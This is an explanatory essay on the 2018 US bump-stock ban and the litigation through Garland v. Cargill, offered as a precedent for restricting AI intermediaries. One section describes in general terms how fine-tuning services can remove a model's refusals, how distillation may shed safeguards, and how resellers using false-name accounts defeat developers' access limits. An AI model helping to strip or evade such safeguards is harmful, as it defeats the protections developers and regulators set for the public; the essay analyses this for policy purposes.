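# The 2018 US bump-stock ban as a precedent for restricting AI intermediaries

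## The gun law, the device and the AI services being compared

A bump stock replaces a semi-automatic rifle's stock, the part that rests against the shooter's shoulder. It uses the gun's recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against a still finger, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the US agency that classifies firearms and parts, reclassified bump stocks as machine guns in its rule *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018). This made them illegal to own, although Congress had not changed the statute. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), and ATF deleted it from its regulations in May 2026.

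AI developers face a similar problem. They withhold some of their models' capabilities from everyone or from particular groups, and governments have begun to add their own limits. Many other businesses operate between the models and their users, and a few of them restore access to capabilities that the developer or the law has withheld. A legislator who wants to stop those few without harming the rest might look to the bump-stock ban for guidance. Whether the ban is a useful guide depends on the wording of a gun statute, what a bump stock does to a rifle, and how people access AI models.

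### The statute

Congress first restricted machine guns in the National Firearms Act of 1934. Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted in her dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling that submachine guns had come onto the commercial market in the 1920s, and that gangsters such as Al Capone used them to rob banks and ambush police. Some guns of the time fired continuously after one pull of a trigger or push of a button, while others fired only as long as the shooter held the trigger back. Their internal mechanisms also varied. Congress defined machine guns by what they do, without naming models.

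That definition, as later amended, is now in the Internal Revenue Code at 26 U.S.C. § 5845(b). It defines a "machinegun" as a weapon that "automatically" fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". It also covers a weapon that is designed to fire this way or can readily be restored to firing this way, so a temporarily disabled machine gun still counts.

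The definition does not mention speed. A gun that keeps firing from a single function of the trigger is a machine gun at any rate of fire, and one that needs a new function of the trigger for each shot is not. Most people would probably say the law singles out machine guns because they fire fast, and bump stocks found a market because the words Congress chose did not match that reason. The main dispute in the courts became whether "a single function of the trigger" describes the trigger's movement or the shooter's act.

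A second sentence in the same subsection extends the term to parts. It covers the frame or receiver of a machine gun, which is the body that holds the working parts. It also covers "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun, any combination of parts "designed and intended" for that use, and any set of parts from which a person could assemble a machine gun, if that person possesses or controls them all. Before 1986 the conversion wording covered only combinations. Congress added single parts that year under a stricter test, which excludes a part that has another genuine purpose. The test for combinations does not include the words "solely and exclusively".

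This is an anti-circumvention clause, which extends a law to parts, services or acts meant to get round its main prohibition. It is fairly aggressive, since a small piece of metal with no gun attached can legally count as a machine gun. But the part has to convert a weapon "into a machinegun", as the first sentence defines that term, so the clause covers more objects but no new kind of firing. If a rifle with a bump stock fires only one shot per function of the trigger, the clause does not cover the stock, even if its maker openly sold it as a way to imitate automatic fire.

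After 1934 civilians could still acquire new machine guns by complying with federal controls, until the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 ended that. Section 922(o) in Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for any person "to transfer or possess a machinegun", with exceptions for federal, state and local government and those acting under its authority, and for guns that someone lawfully possessed before the ban took effect. ATF's *Transfer or possession of machine guns*, the regulation that restates the ban, gives the effective date as May 19, 1986.

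The supply of machine guns that civilians may trade has therefore not grown for forty years, and prices have risen. ATF said in 2018 that the premium on automatic weapons spurred inventors and manufacturers to develop devices designed to imitate automatic fire while leaving the rifle legally semi-automatic.

The freeze also made each decision about what counts as a machine gun more consequential. Bump stocks did not exist in May 1986, so none qualified for the exception for older guns. Once ATF classified them as machine guns, owners could not register them and had to destroy them or give them up. Without that classification, they were ordinary accessories, which manufacturers sold online with no serial number and no background check on the buyer. The statute has no middle category, such as a device that people may own with a licence.

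Gun owners are still contesting the freeze. In *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), a Texas club and three individuals now argue that Congress had no power under the Constitution's Commerce Clause to enact section 922(o). On November 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit voted 9 to 8 against sending the case directly to all its active judges. The vote was procedural and leaves the ban in force, but the one-vote margin suggests that the ban's future in that court is less secure than its age would imply.

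### The device

Sotomayor wrote that before automatic weapons, a shooter had to reload and pull the trigger again to fire another shot. A semi-automatic rifle does the reloading: each press of the trigger fires one shot, and the rifle then ejects the spent cartridge and loads a new one. To fire again, the shooter has to let the trigger move forward, which resets it, and then press it again. A machine gun in automatic mode keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down and has ammunition.

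A bump stock changes how the trigger and finger meet, without altering the trigger mechanism. It lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth and gives the shooter a ledge on which to rest a finger. After the first shot, recoil drives the rifle backward, away from the finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand pushes the rifle forward, which brings the trigger back into the finger and fires the next shot. The cycle repeats for as long as the shooter keeps up the pressure. Practised shooters can get a similar effect without the device, a technique known as bump firing, but it takes much more strength and control.

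No Supreme Court justice disputed this account of how the device works. The trigger moves once for every shot, as it does on any semi-automatic rifle, while the finger stays still. Six justices thought the separate trigger movement for each shot settled the case, and three thought the shooter's single act of starting the sequence mattered more. The decision did not cover mechanical bump stocks, in which an internal spring replaces the shooter's forward push.

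Sotomayor's dissent gives rates of fire, in rounds per minute:

| Shooter and weapon | Rounds per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary person, AR-15-style semi-automatic rifle | about 60 |
| Professional sport shooter, same type of rifle | up to 180 |
| Same type of rifle with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| Military M16 in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

The figures for the ordinary shooter and the bump stock come from the oral argument, the professional's from a brief by the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, and the M16's from the Defense Department. They should be good enough for a rough comparison, and the majority did not contest them. A bump stock lets an ordinary shooter fire between seven and thirteen times as fast. Even the slowest bump-stock rate is more than double the professional's rate by hand, and the fastest rates overlap with the M16's. Justice Samuel Alito,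 who voted with the majority, accepted that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the text left him no choice.

### The AI services

The AI models at issue are programs that answer questions, write text or code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. A developer trains a model through a long automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

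Most people use a model through the developer's own app or website and never see its weights. The developer runs the model, knows which account sent each request and can read or scan what passes through. Programmers more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive the answers. The developer still runs the model, but the account it sees may belong to a company with a million customers of its own. Such a company is an intermediary, a firm or service between the developer and the person who uses the model. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Once someone has downloaded one of these open-weight models, the developer cannot see how it is used or recall the file.

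Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving help its developer or the law has restricted. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. They run filters, often smaller AI models, that check users' questions and the model's answers. They also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and, for some services, check who the customer is. Only the training remains in a downloaded model, because its effects are stored in the weights. Filters, monitoring and account checks are part of the service around the model, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out.

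Intermediaries come in several kinds, and most of their business is routine. One kind, the wrapper, is an application that passes users' requests to another company's model, adding its own instructions and interface. Examples include a homework tutor that tells the model to give hints but not the answer, and a tool that drafts leases for estate agents. The added instructions can make a model stricter than its developer left it, as the tutor's do, or make it more likely to give answers the developer meant to rule out.

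A reseller sells access to another company's model, with or without that company's permission. Many have permission. For example, a cloud provider may offer corporate customers a dozen developers' models under one contract and one bill. A reseller without permission may open accounts under false names and sell access to customers the developer has turned away.

Fine-tuning services alter the model itself. They train an existing model on a customer's data so that it learns, for example, an insurer's house style for claims reports or the vocabulary of a hospital department. This training can also make the model less likely to decline harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it. Distillation is a related practice that leaves the original model unchanged. Someone collects many of its outputs and trains a second model on them. The second model acquires some of the first one's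 abilities but may not acquire its safeguards.

These services can undo limits on a model's behaviour and limits on access to it. A limit on behaviour restricts what the model will do, whoever is asking. If a developer has trained its model to decline requests for working malicious software, the model should refuse a schoolchild and a professor alike. A limit on access restricts who may use the model. A developer may shut out customers in certain countries, people under a certain age, or anyone whose account it has closed for abuse, even though the model might answer all of them.

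Behaviour limits and access limits fail in different ways. A fine-tuning service that strips out refusals defeats a behaviour limit, and an inspector could find the change by testing the altered model. An unauthorised reseller defeats an access limit without changing how the model behaves, so an inspector would have to look for evidence in contracts, payments and account records instead. Some limits combine the two. For example, a developer might let its model help vetted security firms, but not the public, with hacking techniques. An intermediary that lends out a vetted firm's account would then both break an access rule and give a stranger the restricted behaviour.

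Gun law also has both kinds of limit, in separate sections. The definition in section 5845(b) describes what a weapon does. Section 922(o) determines who may have such a weapon, through its exceptions for governments and for owners from before May 1986. The bump-stock dispute was almost entirely about the definition. No one argued that Michael Cargill, the Texan who surrendered two bump stocks and sued, should be barred from owning them because of who he was.

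The proposed parallel has three parts: a base product that is lawful to sell, a capability that the law or the maker restricts, and a third-party add-on that supplies the capability anyway. With guns, these are the semi-automatic rifle, automatic fire and the bump stock. With AI, they are the model as its developer offers it, the help or access that the developer or a law withholds, and the wrapper, reseller or fine-tuning service that provides it. No court, agency or scholar appears to have drawn this comparison, so its value depends on how closely the two cases match. One difference is that many AI models learned the restricted material in training and have safeguards on top of it, so an add-on can restore a capability the model already had, whereas a semi-automatic rifle is made without automatic fire.

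## 1986 to 2019: from case-by-case letters to a national ban

The freeze on civilian machine guns gave inventors a reason to develop imitations, and ATF began receiving requests to classify these devices in 1988. The requests increased significantly after 2004. Many involved rifle models that Congress had prohibited as "semiautomatic assault weapons" until that ban expired in September 2004.

ATF assessed devices one at a time. An inventor could send a sample to its Firearms Technology Branch, which examined it and replied by letter. ATF did not publish these letters, citing privacy and proprietary rights. In the Washington Free Beacon's *ATF Explains Bump Fire Stock Approval*, the agency said each letter applied only to the item submitted and not to similar items from another maker. A favourable letter gave a small manufacturer the confidence to start production, but ATF could later withdraw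 it, as it did with the Florida inventor Bill Akins.

### The Akins Accelerator

Akins, a former Marine, began working on his device after watching footage of anti-aircraft guns recoiling heavily, according to the Associated Press (2017). Gun owners had for decades braced rifles against their hips to fire them faster, and in 1996 he built an attachment that had the same effect. His Akins Accelerator was a moulded stock that let the rifle slide inside it. Recoil drove the rifle backward, and an internal spring pushed it forward so that the trigger hit the shooter's finger again. Akins patented the design in 2000, and ATF noted that he advertised a firing rate of about 650 rounds per minute.

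*William Akins v. United States* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit's decision in his later lawsuit, recounts Akins's dealings with ATF. In March 2002 he asked the agency whether his device was a machine gun, writing that "the practical effect is equivalent to a fully-automatic machinegun". ATF tested a prototype, which broke, and concluded that the device was neither a machine gun nor a conversion part, because the rifle had not fired more than one shot by a single function of the trigger. Akins worried that this letter might not cover a device that worked properly, so he asked again. In January 2004 ATF replied that it had ruled on the "theory of operation", which was clear despite the breakage.

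He went into production only after that. Shea (2007), in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, described a company that had done everything right: it obtained two letters, sent out about a hundred test units, revised the design and began selling at firearms shows.

In August 2006 ATF noticed that the company was quoting ATF's letters on its website. A customer also asked the agency for a written decision on the device as sold, fitted to a Ruger 10/22 rifle. ATF obtained and tested one, and found that a single pull of the trigger started a cycle of fire that continued until the shooter let go, the weapon malfunctioned or the ammunition ran out. In November it told Akins that its earlier letters were "overruled". In December it issued a general policy, ATF Ruling 2006-2, and in January 2007 it ordered him to hand over his recoil springs.

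ATF gave different explanations for this reversal. One was that the device it first tested had misfired, but it had assured Akins in 2004 that the failure made no difference. ATF's 2018 explanation is more convincing. In 2002 it had read "single function of the trigger" as a single movement of the trigger, and in 2006 it decided that the phrase included a single pull by the shooter.

That change affected more than one product. Under a test that counts movements of the trigger, like the one the Supreme Court adopted in 2024, no bump stock would count as a machine gun, with or without a spring. Under a test that counts the shooter's pulls, a bump stock's classification depends on whether the rifle fires "automatically", and from 2006 to 2018 ATF decided that largely by whether the stock had a spring.

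ATF was fairly lenient with owners of the Accelerator, who could keep the stock. In *Questions and Answers for the Akins Accelerator*, the agency told them to remove the spring, mail it in with their names and addresses, and certify that they understood that putting a spring back would break the law. Anyone who had sold an Accelerator had to name the buyer, so that ATF could account for every device.

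Akins told the Associated Press that the reversal had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and destroyed the business, for which he had taken out a second mortgage. Shea thought the episode exposed a wider problem. He wanted ATF to adopt a complete testing protocol, put thirty years of letters into a database that staff could check for consistency, and take some accountability for the losses that reversals caused.

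Akins sued in May 2008 and lost. In 2009 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, affirmed the decision. The judges held that the "single pull" interpretation fit the statute and its history, and that ATF could "reconsider and rectify" what it saw as a mistake. They saw no need for a hearing because Akins had received notice and had sent the agency a lengthy written objection. The Court of Federal Claims refused him compensation because he had voluntarily entered a heavily regulated business.

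ATF relied on both decisions when it banned bump stocks in 2018, but they gave it limited reason for confidence. The Eleventh Circuit had ruled on a device with a spring and had presumed the agency's action valid, as the law then required. Its opinion was also unpublished, which limits its force as precedent.

### Bump stocks without springs

When ATF told owners that the Accelerator was legal without its spring, it also told other designers what to leave out. *Bump-Fires and Similar Devices*, compiled by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, lists two approvals in June 2008, one for an inventor named Foeller and one, eight days later, for an Akins device. ATF was defending its ban on the spring-driven Accelerator in court at the time, so the Akins device it approved presumably had no spring.

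In June 2010, ATF gave Slide Fire, a Texas company, the approval that created a mass market for bump stocks. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* quotes a letter from that month in which ATF found that a stock had "no automatically functioning mechanical parts or springs". The shooter had to push forward constantly with one hand and pull back with the other. ATF concluded that the stock was a firearm part that federal gun law did not regulate.

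The two devices differed in what pushed the rifle forward. The Accelerator used a spring, while the Slide Fire stock relied on the shooter's arm. Removing the spring does not seem to have reduced the rate of fire much, since the 650 rounds per minute that Akins advertised is near the middle of the 400 to 800 range for bump stocks without springs.

Slide Fire's founder, Jeremiah Cottle, told a Texas newspaper in 2011 that the company had sold 35,000 units in its first 11 months. Its stocks cost between $179.95 and $425.95, and by 2012 at least one competitor was selling a version for $99.99. ATF later estimated that as many as seven American manufacturers had entered the market since 2010, though patent litigation cut the number to three. Akins had sold his patent to a company that later litigated against Slide Fire.

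ATF counted ten letters it issued between 2008 and 2017 that cleared bump stocks without springs, though the Supreme Court later put the number of such decisions at more than ten. In some letters ATF relied on the absence of springs or other automatic parts. In others it found that the stock did not start an automatic firing cycle that continued until the shooter let go or the ammunition ran out. ATF did not explain at length in any of the letters what "automatically" meant.

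ATF's results were more consistent than its reasoning. In 2015 it classified as a machine gun a device that used recoil energy to work the trigger again while the shooter kept up constant pressure on it. It reached the same conclusion in 2016 about two battery-powered devices that pushed the trigger forward after each shot, and in September 2017, weeks before the Las Vegas shooting, about the battery-powered Auto Glove. ATF usually classified a device as a machine gun if a mechanism did the repeated work, but treated it as an accessory if the shooter's own arm did. Several manufacturers designed their devices to qualify as accessories under that distinction.

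ATF also defended its position when challenged. In March 2013 a member of Congress asked it to withdraw its approval of the Slide Fire stock and classify all bump stocks as machine guns. ATF went through the parts of the statutory definition in its reply and told him that federal firearms law did not cover stocks of this type. In July 2017, in a lawsuit over a different rapid-fire device, the Justice Department told a federal court that bump stocks were not machine guns because the shooter had to push and pull the rifle by hand to keep it firing. The question drew national attention about ten weeks later.

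### Las Vegas and the choice between Congress and ATF

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel room opened fire on the crowd at an outdoor concert. He used several AR-type rifles fitted with bump stocks, which let him fire several hundred rounds in a short time. ATF put the toll at 58 killed and about 500 wounded. The Associated Press reported that he brought 12 bump stocks to the room. Investigators recovered two models, both from the same manufacturer.

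Four days later the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights lobby, called on ATF to review whether bump stocks complied with federal law. Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's chief executive, said in WHDH's *Feinstein Congress not exec branch must ban bump stocks* that he wanted ATF to "draw a bright line" and worried that Congress would blur it by adding new restrictions on semi-automatic rifles. In December 2018 the NRA (2018) said it had asked Congress to let ATF review its earlier decisions because lawmakers had overwhelmingly supported proposals that went far beyond bump stocks.

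Democrats and some Republicans wanted a statute. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, sponsored a bill to ban bump stocks and other devices that increase a rifle's rate of fire. Republicans generally preferred to have ATF act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dianne Feinstein rejects ATF review of bump stocks*. None of the bills to ban bump stocks became law.

Feinstein warned repeatedly that a regulation would not last. Soon after the shooting, she gave a political reason in CBS News' *Sen. Dianne Feinstein on banning bump stocks*: "We need a law. It can't be changed by another president." Her main reason, given in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein Statement on ATF Rulemaking on Bump Stocks*, was legal. ATF had told Congress that it lacked the authority to regulate bump stocks. If it reversed its position, she argued, manufacturers would sue at once and use the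 "agency flip flop" to tie up the regulation for years.

She had a bill to promote, and so had reason to stress the weakness of the alternative, but ATF officials said much the same thing. In October 2017 they indicated to House lawmakers that new limits would require legislation, the Washington Examiner (2017) reported. An association representing the agency's staff agreed. When asked at a Senate hearing whether opponents could challenge a regulation in court, ATF's acting director, Thomas Brandon, replied, "I've been told that by some attorneys, yes, sir," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ATF Director*.

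The Justice Department, which includes ATF, went ahead anyway. On December 26, 2017, it published an advance notice, which agencies use to gather information before proposing a rule. The department asked mainly about sales, prices and manufacturing costs. It received more than 115,000 comments, most of which did not answer its questions.

On February 20, 2018, President Donald Trump sent the Attorney General a memorandum directing the department to finish reviewing those comments and, as quickly as possible, propose a rule "banning all devices that turn legal weapons into machineguns". The department published its proposal on March 29 and took comments until June 27. This time it received more than 186,000, of which 119,264 supported the rule and 66,182 opposed it. Many on both sides were form letters or petition signatures, so the totals are a better indication of which groups had organised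 than of public opinion. Almost 48,000 comments argued that ATF had no authority to regulate bump stocks.

Many opponents called the rule a political reaction to a single crime. ATF answered that the shooting had prompted its review but was not the legal basis for the ban. It argued that the rule was "not a discretionary policy decision" because bump stocks met Congress's definition of a machine gun and the agency had to apply that definition. This argument answered complaints that ATF lacked evidence about crime, but it also meant that the rule could survive only if ATF's new reading of the definition was correct. The agency had applied a different reading for most of a decade.

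### The wording of the rule

Acting Attorney General Matthew Whitaker signed the final rule on December 18, 2018, and the government published it on December 26. The rule added two sentences to the regulatory definition of a machine gun, one defining the statute's key terms and the other stating that the definition included bump stocks.

ATF defined "automatically" as "functioning as the result of a self-acting or self-regulating mechanism" that allows a weapon to fire multiple rounds through a single function of the trigger. It took this definition from 1930s dictionaries and a 2009 appeals court decision. It defined "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous ...". To support this, it cited 1934 congressional testimony in which the NRA's president treated a single pull and a single function of the trigger as the same thing. That testimony is less decisive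 than it sounds, because the two phrases would normally have described the same event on the guns under discussion in 1934, so the witness had no reason to choose between them.

ATF added the words "and analogous motions" after a commenter pointed out that its proposal mentioned only a pull of the trigger. Read literally, the proposal would have excluded a gun that fired continuously at the push of a button, a voice command or a swipe on a touchscreen. The commenter predicted a new market in fully automatic weapons that were not legally machine guns. The literal reading would also have excluded some existing machine guns, including the M134 Minigun, that used a button or an electric switch as the trigger.

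Under these definitions, only the first shot from a rifle with a bump stock involved a pull. ATF did not count the trigger's later contacts with the stationary finger as pulls, because the shooter does nothing further to the trigger. It called the stock a self-regulating mechanism because the stock limits the recoil, which the shooter would otherwise have to control, to a slide of about an inch and a half.

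More than 17,000 commenters said this description was wrong. They pointed out that a bump stock has no spring or other part that stores energy and pushes the rifle forward, and they proposed a test in which the shooter fires with only the trigger hand. A machine gun would keep firing, but a rifle with a bump stock would not, because the other hand has to push it forward after each shot. ATF replied that the other hand never touches the trigger, and that the statute does not require a gun to fire repeatedly in one hand. This reply does not refute the commenters' main point. The agency had relied on the same forward push for years, most recently in its July 2017 court filing, to show that these stocks did not fire automatically, but it now called that reasoning a mistake.

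Thousands of commenters raised a related difficulty, asking whether ATF would also have to ban belt loops if bump stocks were machine guns. A shooter can bump fire an ordinary semi-automatic rifle by hooking a thumb through a belt loop, resting the thumb against the trigger and pushing the rifle forward with the other hand. Some people use rubber bands.

ATF said the ban did not cover belt loops or rubber bands. It reasoned that a belt loop has another primary purpose and helps with bump firing only incidentally. The loop steadies the thumb, but the shooter still has to control how far the rifle recoils and keep it moving along the right line, which a bump stock does for the shooter. ATF conceded that these manual techniques might also produce continuous fire from a single pull. The exclusion therefore depended entirely on the word "automatically", and on a distinction between a device that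 guides recoil and a person who does. That distinction works for belt loops but is harder to apply to rubber bands, because elastic can store and return energy much as the Akins spring did. ATF grouped the two together without discussing this difference.

The rule also left commercial binary triggers legal. These fire one shot when the shooter pulls the trigger and another when the shooter releases it, and ATF treated the release as a separate function. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein Statement on Regulation to Ban Bump Stocks*, Feinstein objected to such gaps, noting that the regulation would not reach every device that speeds up a semi-automatic rifle. She also called ATF's distinction between bumping and pulling the trigger a "dubious analysis" that manufacturers would exploit in court. In an article quoted by Congressional Digest, she noted that Gun Owners of America, another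 gun-rights group, announced within hours of the final rule's release that it would sue.

### The alternatives ATF rejected

Owners had 90 days from publication, until March 26, 2019, to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an ATF office. The rule did not exempt existing owners, even those who had bought a bump stock while ATF was stating in its letters that the devices were legal. One gun-rights organisation called this entrapment and warned that owners could face up to ten years in prison. ATF replied that it was entitled to correct its mistakes, and that owners would face punishment only for possession after the deadline.

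Commenters suggested many gentler approaches, and several hundred asked ATF to let owners register their bump stocks. ATF had set a precedent in 1994, when it reclassified certain shotguns as "destructive devices" and gave owners seven years to register them. ATF answered that it could not open a register for bump stocks because the 1986 freeze applies to machine guns and not to destructive devices.

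ATF gave similar answers to most of the other proposals. It said that background checks and licences for buyers would require Congress to create a new class of firearm, and that a ban limited to future sales would leave people in possession of machine guns, which the statute forbids. It also said it had no power to set a quota, impose a tax or grant a medical exemption to people who had difficulty pulling a trigger. It had no money for a buy-back, and it argued that the Constitution did not require compensation when the government banned dangerous property, citing Akins's failed claim.

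A commenter suggested letting owners keep a bump stock if they removed the ledge that holds the trigger finger in place. This resembled ATF's offer to Akins's customers, who could mail in the spring that, in ATF's view, made the Accelerator illegal. ATF refused the new proposal because the rifle would still slide and a shooter could hold the finger still without the ledge. For stocks without a spring, ATF objected to the sliding design itself, so an owner could not make one legal by removing a part.

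Congress could have chosen a licence, a register or a ban on new sales. ATF could only apply the definition of a machine gun, which did not allow any of these options.

### Costs and compliance

ATF estimated that the rule would cost $312.1 million over ten years, before discounting:

| Type of cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lost future production and sales | $198.9 million |
| Bump stocks that owners had to give up | $102.5 million |
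| Disposal | $9.4 million |
| Government costs | $1.3 million |

The ATF did not quantify the benefits, citing a lack of data. It expected the ban to reduce casualties in mass shootings and the danger to police and medical crews, but acknowledged that it knew of only one shooting in which anyone had used a bump stock.

The cost estimate depended on how many bump stocks were in circulation, which nobody knew. ATF estimated between 280,000 and 520,000. For the low figure, it assumed that sales across the whole market stayed at 35,000 a year, Slide Fire's early sales rate, from 2010 to 2017. For the high figure, its main estimate, it assumed sales of 75,000 a year from 2012 onward. It got that rate by extrapolating from a handful of retailers' sales reports to more than 2,000 other retailers, after guessing how many were medium-sized and how many small. A commenter separately estimated 400,000.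 Any of these figures could be well off, and none includes homemade stocks.

The number of bump stocks does not show how many people owned them, because one person could have several, as the Las Vegas gunman did. ATF did not try to estimate how many people the ban affected.

The market had started to shrink before the rule took effect. Three of the four large retailers that ATF knew of had stopped selling bump stocks because of the shooting. Two of the three remaining manufacturers appeared to have stopped production during 2018 because they could not get liability insurance. Slide Fire had announced that it was closing. Eleven states, including Florida and Vermont, had passed their own bans. ATF tried to account for the retailers' withdrawal when it projected lost sales, but could not measure the effect of the state laws.

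ATF expected owners to bring in about a quarter of the bump stocks, or 130,000. In its notice deleting the rule (Federal Register, 2026), the agency put the actual number at about 965. That is less than one percent of what it had expected, and between one in 290 and one in 540 of the bump stocks it thought were in circulation.

The 965 surrenders are compatible with either widespread compliance or widespread defiance, because owners could also destroy their bump stocks at home and did not have to report it. ATF encouraged them to do so. Most bump stocks were plastic, so a hammer was enough. ATF estimated that destroying one would take 15 minutes and cost the owner $3.40 in time, while a trip to an ATF office would cost $24.98, so an owner who wanted to obey the law had little reason to make the trip.

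Some commenters gave ATF reasons to expect defiance. A few said that they, or people they knew, would not comply. Others pointed out that Massachusetts had collected few bump stocks after restricting them. One sent in a working substitute made from glue, epoxy, a pistol grip, steel rods and Lego bricks to show how easily people could replace what they gave up. ATF responded to these comments mostly with instructions for destroying a bump stock.

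With the Akins Accelerator, ATF had asked for a name, an address and a signed certificate with every spring, and had traced devices through their sellers. That was feasible because the product was new and had perhaps a few hundred buyers. By 2018, after ten letters and eight years of unrecorded sales, ATF had no comparable way to find the owners of several hundred thousand bump stocks. After the Supreme Court struck down the rule, ATF offered to return surrendered bump stocks to their owners, according to the Federal Register notice, but people who had destroyed theirs could not get them back.

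## 2019 to 2024: the court challenges and Garland v. Cargill

Gun owners and gun-rights groups began suing in December 2018, before the ban took effect, and federal judges disagreed about its legality for the next five years. They were interpreting the same statute, and nobody seriously disputed how a bump stock works. Much of the early disagreement was about what a court should do when a criminal statute is unclear and an agency has published its own reading, a question that comes before the meaning of "trigger."

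### Two rules for an unclear statute

Judges had two conflicting rules for that situation. Under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, a judge who found the statute ambiguous on the disputed point had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another reading seemed better. The theory was that Congress had left a gap for the agency to fill. Under the rule of lenity, a judge resolves doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. Courts justify lenity on the grounds that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime and that legislatures should define crimes.

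If the definition of a machine gun was ambiguous, Chevron deference favored ATF, while the rule of lenity favored the bump-stock owner. Lenity arguably applied because possessing a machine gun carries up to ten years in prison. A judge who found the definition unclear could therefore decide the case by choosing which rule to apply first.

### The courts that deferred to ATF

Damien Guedes and other plaintiffs asked the D.C. Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the ban while their lawsuit continued. The court refused, relying on Chevron deference, which neither side had asked it to apply. The government's lawyers had told the court that if the rule could survive only through Chevron, they would prefer to see it set aside.

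ATF's lawyers argued instead that the rule explained what the statute had always meant. The judges recognized that if bump stocks had always been machine guns, everyone who owned one had been committing a felony, including people who bought one while ATF was issuing letters that called the devices legal. Yet ATF had assured owners in the rule that they were "not acting unlawfully" unless they kept a bump stock past the deadline. The court concluded that ATF had made new law, effective from that date, and that its lawyers could not later call it an interpretation. Otherwise an agency could nullify a regulation by changing its argument in court, without the public notice and comment that a repeal requires. The Department of Justice still called the rule "interpretive" when it petitioned the Supreme Court in a later case.

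Guedes argued that the court should apply lenity before Chevron. The court disagreed, citing a 1995 decision in which the Supreme Court deferred to a regulation under the Endangered Species Act even though violations could be crimes. It treated lenity as a last resort for when every other tool of interpretation, including Chevron, has failed. The judges added that ATF had given owners fair warning by publishing the regulation after a comment period.

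The court then found two ambiguities. "Function of the trigger" could mean the trigger's mechanical action or the shooter's pull, and the text did not settle which. "Automatically" could allow for some human effort, since even an automatic sewing machine needs someone to press the pedal and guide the fabric. The court thought ATF was better equipped than judges to make the "pivotal policy choice" between the two readings of the trigger phrase. But ATF had told commenters that the rule was not a discretionary policy decision, so the court was upholding it as the kind of choice the agency had denied making.

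Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She relied on a video in which a shooter fired a rifle with a bump stock using only the trigger hand and got one shot per pull. Continuous fire also required a push from the other hand, so in her view ATF had replaced the statute's single function with "a single function plus".

In 2020, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *Guedes v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the Court should wait for other appeals courts to rule, but wrote separately that *Chevron* did not apply to the statute, because the government had expressly given up any reliance on the doctrine and the law carried criminal penalties.

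The next appeals court to rule applied Chevron even though both parties objected to deference. W. Clark Aposhian, who owned a Slide Fire stock, had sued in Utah. In *Aposhian v. Barr* (2020), Judge Briscoe wrote for a divided Tenth Circuit panel that followed the D.C. Circuit on almost every point. The panel reasoned that Aposhian had invited it to apply the whole Chevron test by citing the first step to argue that the statute was too clear for ATF to reinterpret. It ruled against him at the second step.

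The full Tenth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, then cancelled the rehearing in 2021 and reinstated the panel's decision. Judge Timothy Tymkovich objected that this let an agency "define the very criminal rules it will enforce".

### Upholding the rule without deference

When Guedes's lawsuit returned to the D.C. Circuit for a final ruling, Judge Wilkins (2022) held in *Guedes v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* that ATF's reading of the statute was the best one, so the court had no need to defer to it under Chevron. He relied partly on the word "by". The statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by" a single function of the trigger, and a 1934 dictionary gave "in consequence of" as one meaning of the word. On that reading, the single function is the human act that starts the firing, even if the shooter has to do something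 more to keep it going.

Wilkins also tested the challengers' mechanical reading with two imaginary weapons. In one, a shooter pushes a button and a mechanical hand works the trigger of an ordinary semi-automatic rifle very fast. The challengers conceded that this would be a machine gun, because the button would count as the trigger. Wilkins thought the concession contradicted their definition, because it made the trigger whatever the shooter pressed instead of the lever that releases the hammer.

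The other weapon had no button. One pull of its ordinary trigger would start an internal motor that moved the trigger back and forth until the ammunition ran out, even if the shooter let go. If each movement of the trigger is a separate function, this gun fires one shot per function and is legal. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted that result. But the example supports classifying bump stocks as machine guns less than Wilkins supposed, because the motor-driven gun keeps firing without any action by the shooter after the first pull. A judge could call it a machine gun and still hold that a rifle that stops firing unless someone pushes it forward is not one.

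The challengers' fallback argument was lenity, which Wilkins also rejected. He accepted that ATF's reading was not the only possible one, but he thought lenity applies only to a "grievous ambiguity", where a court has used every interpretive tool and can still only guess at what Congress meant.

### The courts that applied lenity

Michael Cargill lost his trial in Texas and his first appeal, then won in January 2023 when the full Fifth Circuit reheard the case. As the Supreme Court later described that ruling, a majority of the judges found the definition at least ambiguous about bump stocks and held that the rule of lenity required them to resolve the ambiguity in Cargill's favour, which left none for ATF to resolve. Eight judges thought the text clearly excluded bump stocks, so Cargill did not need lenity.

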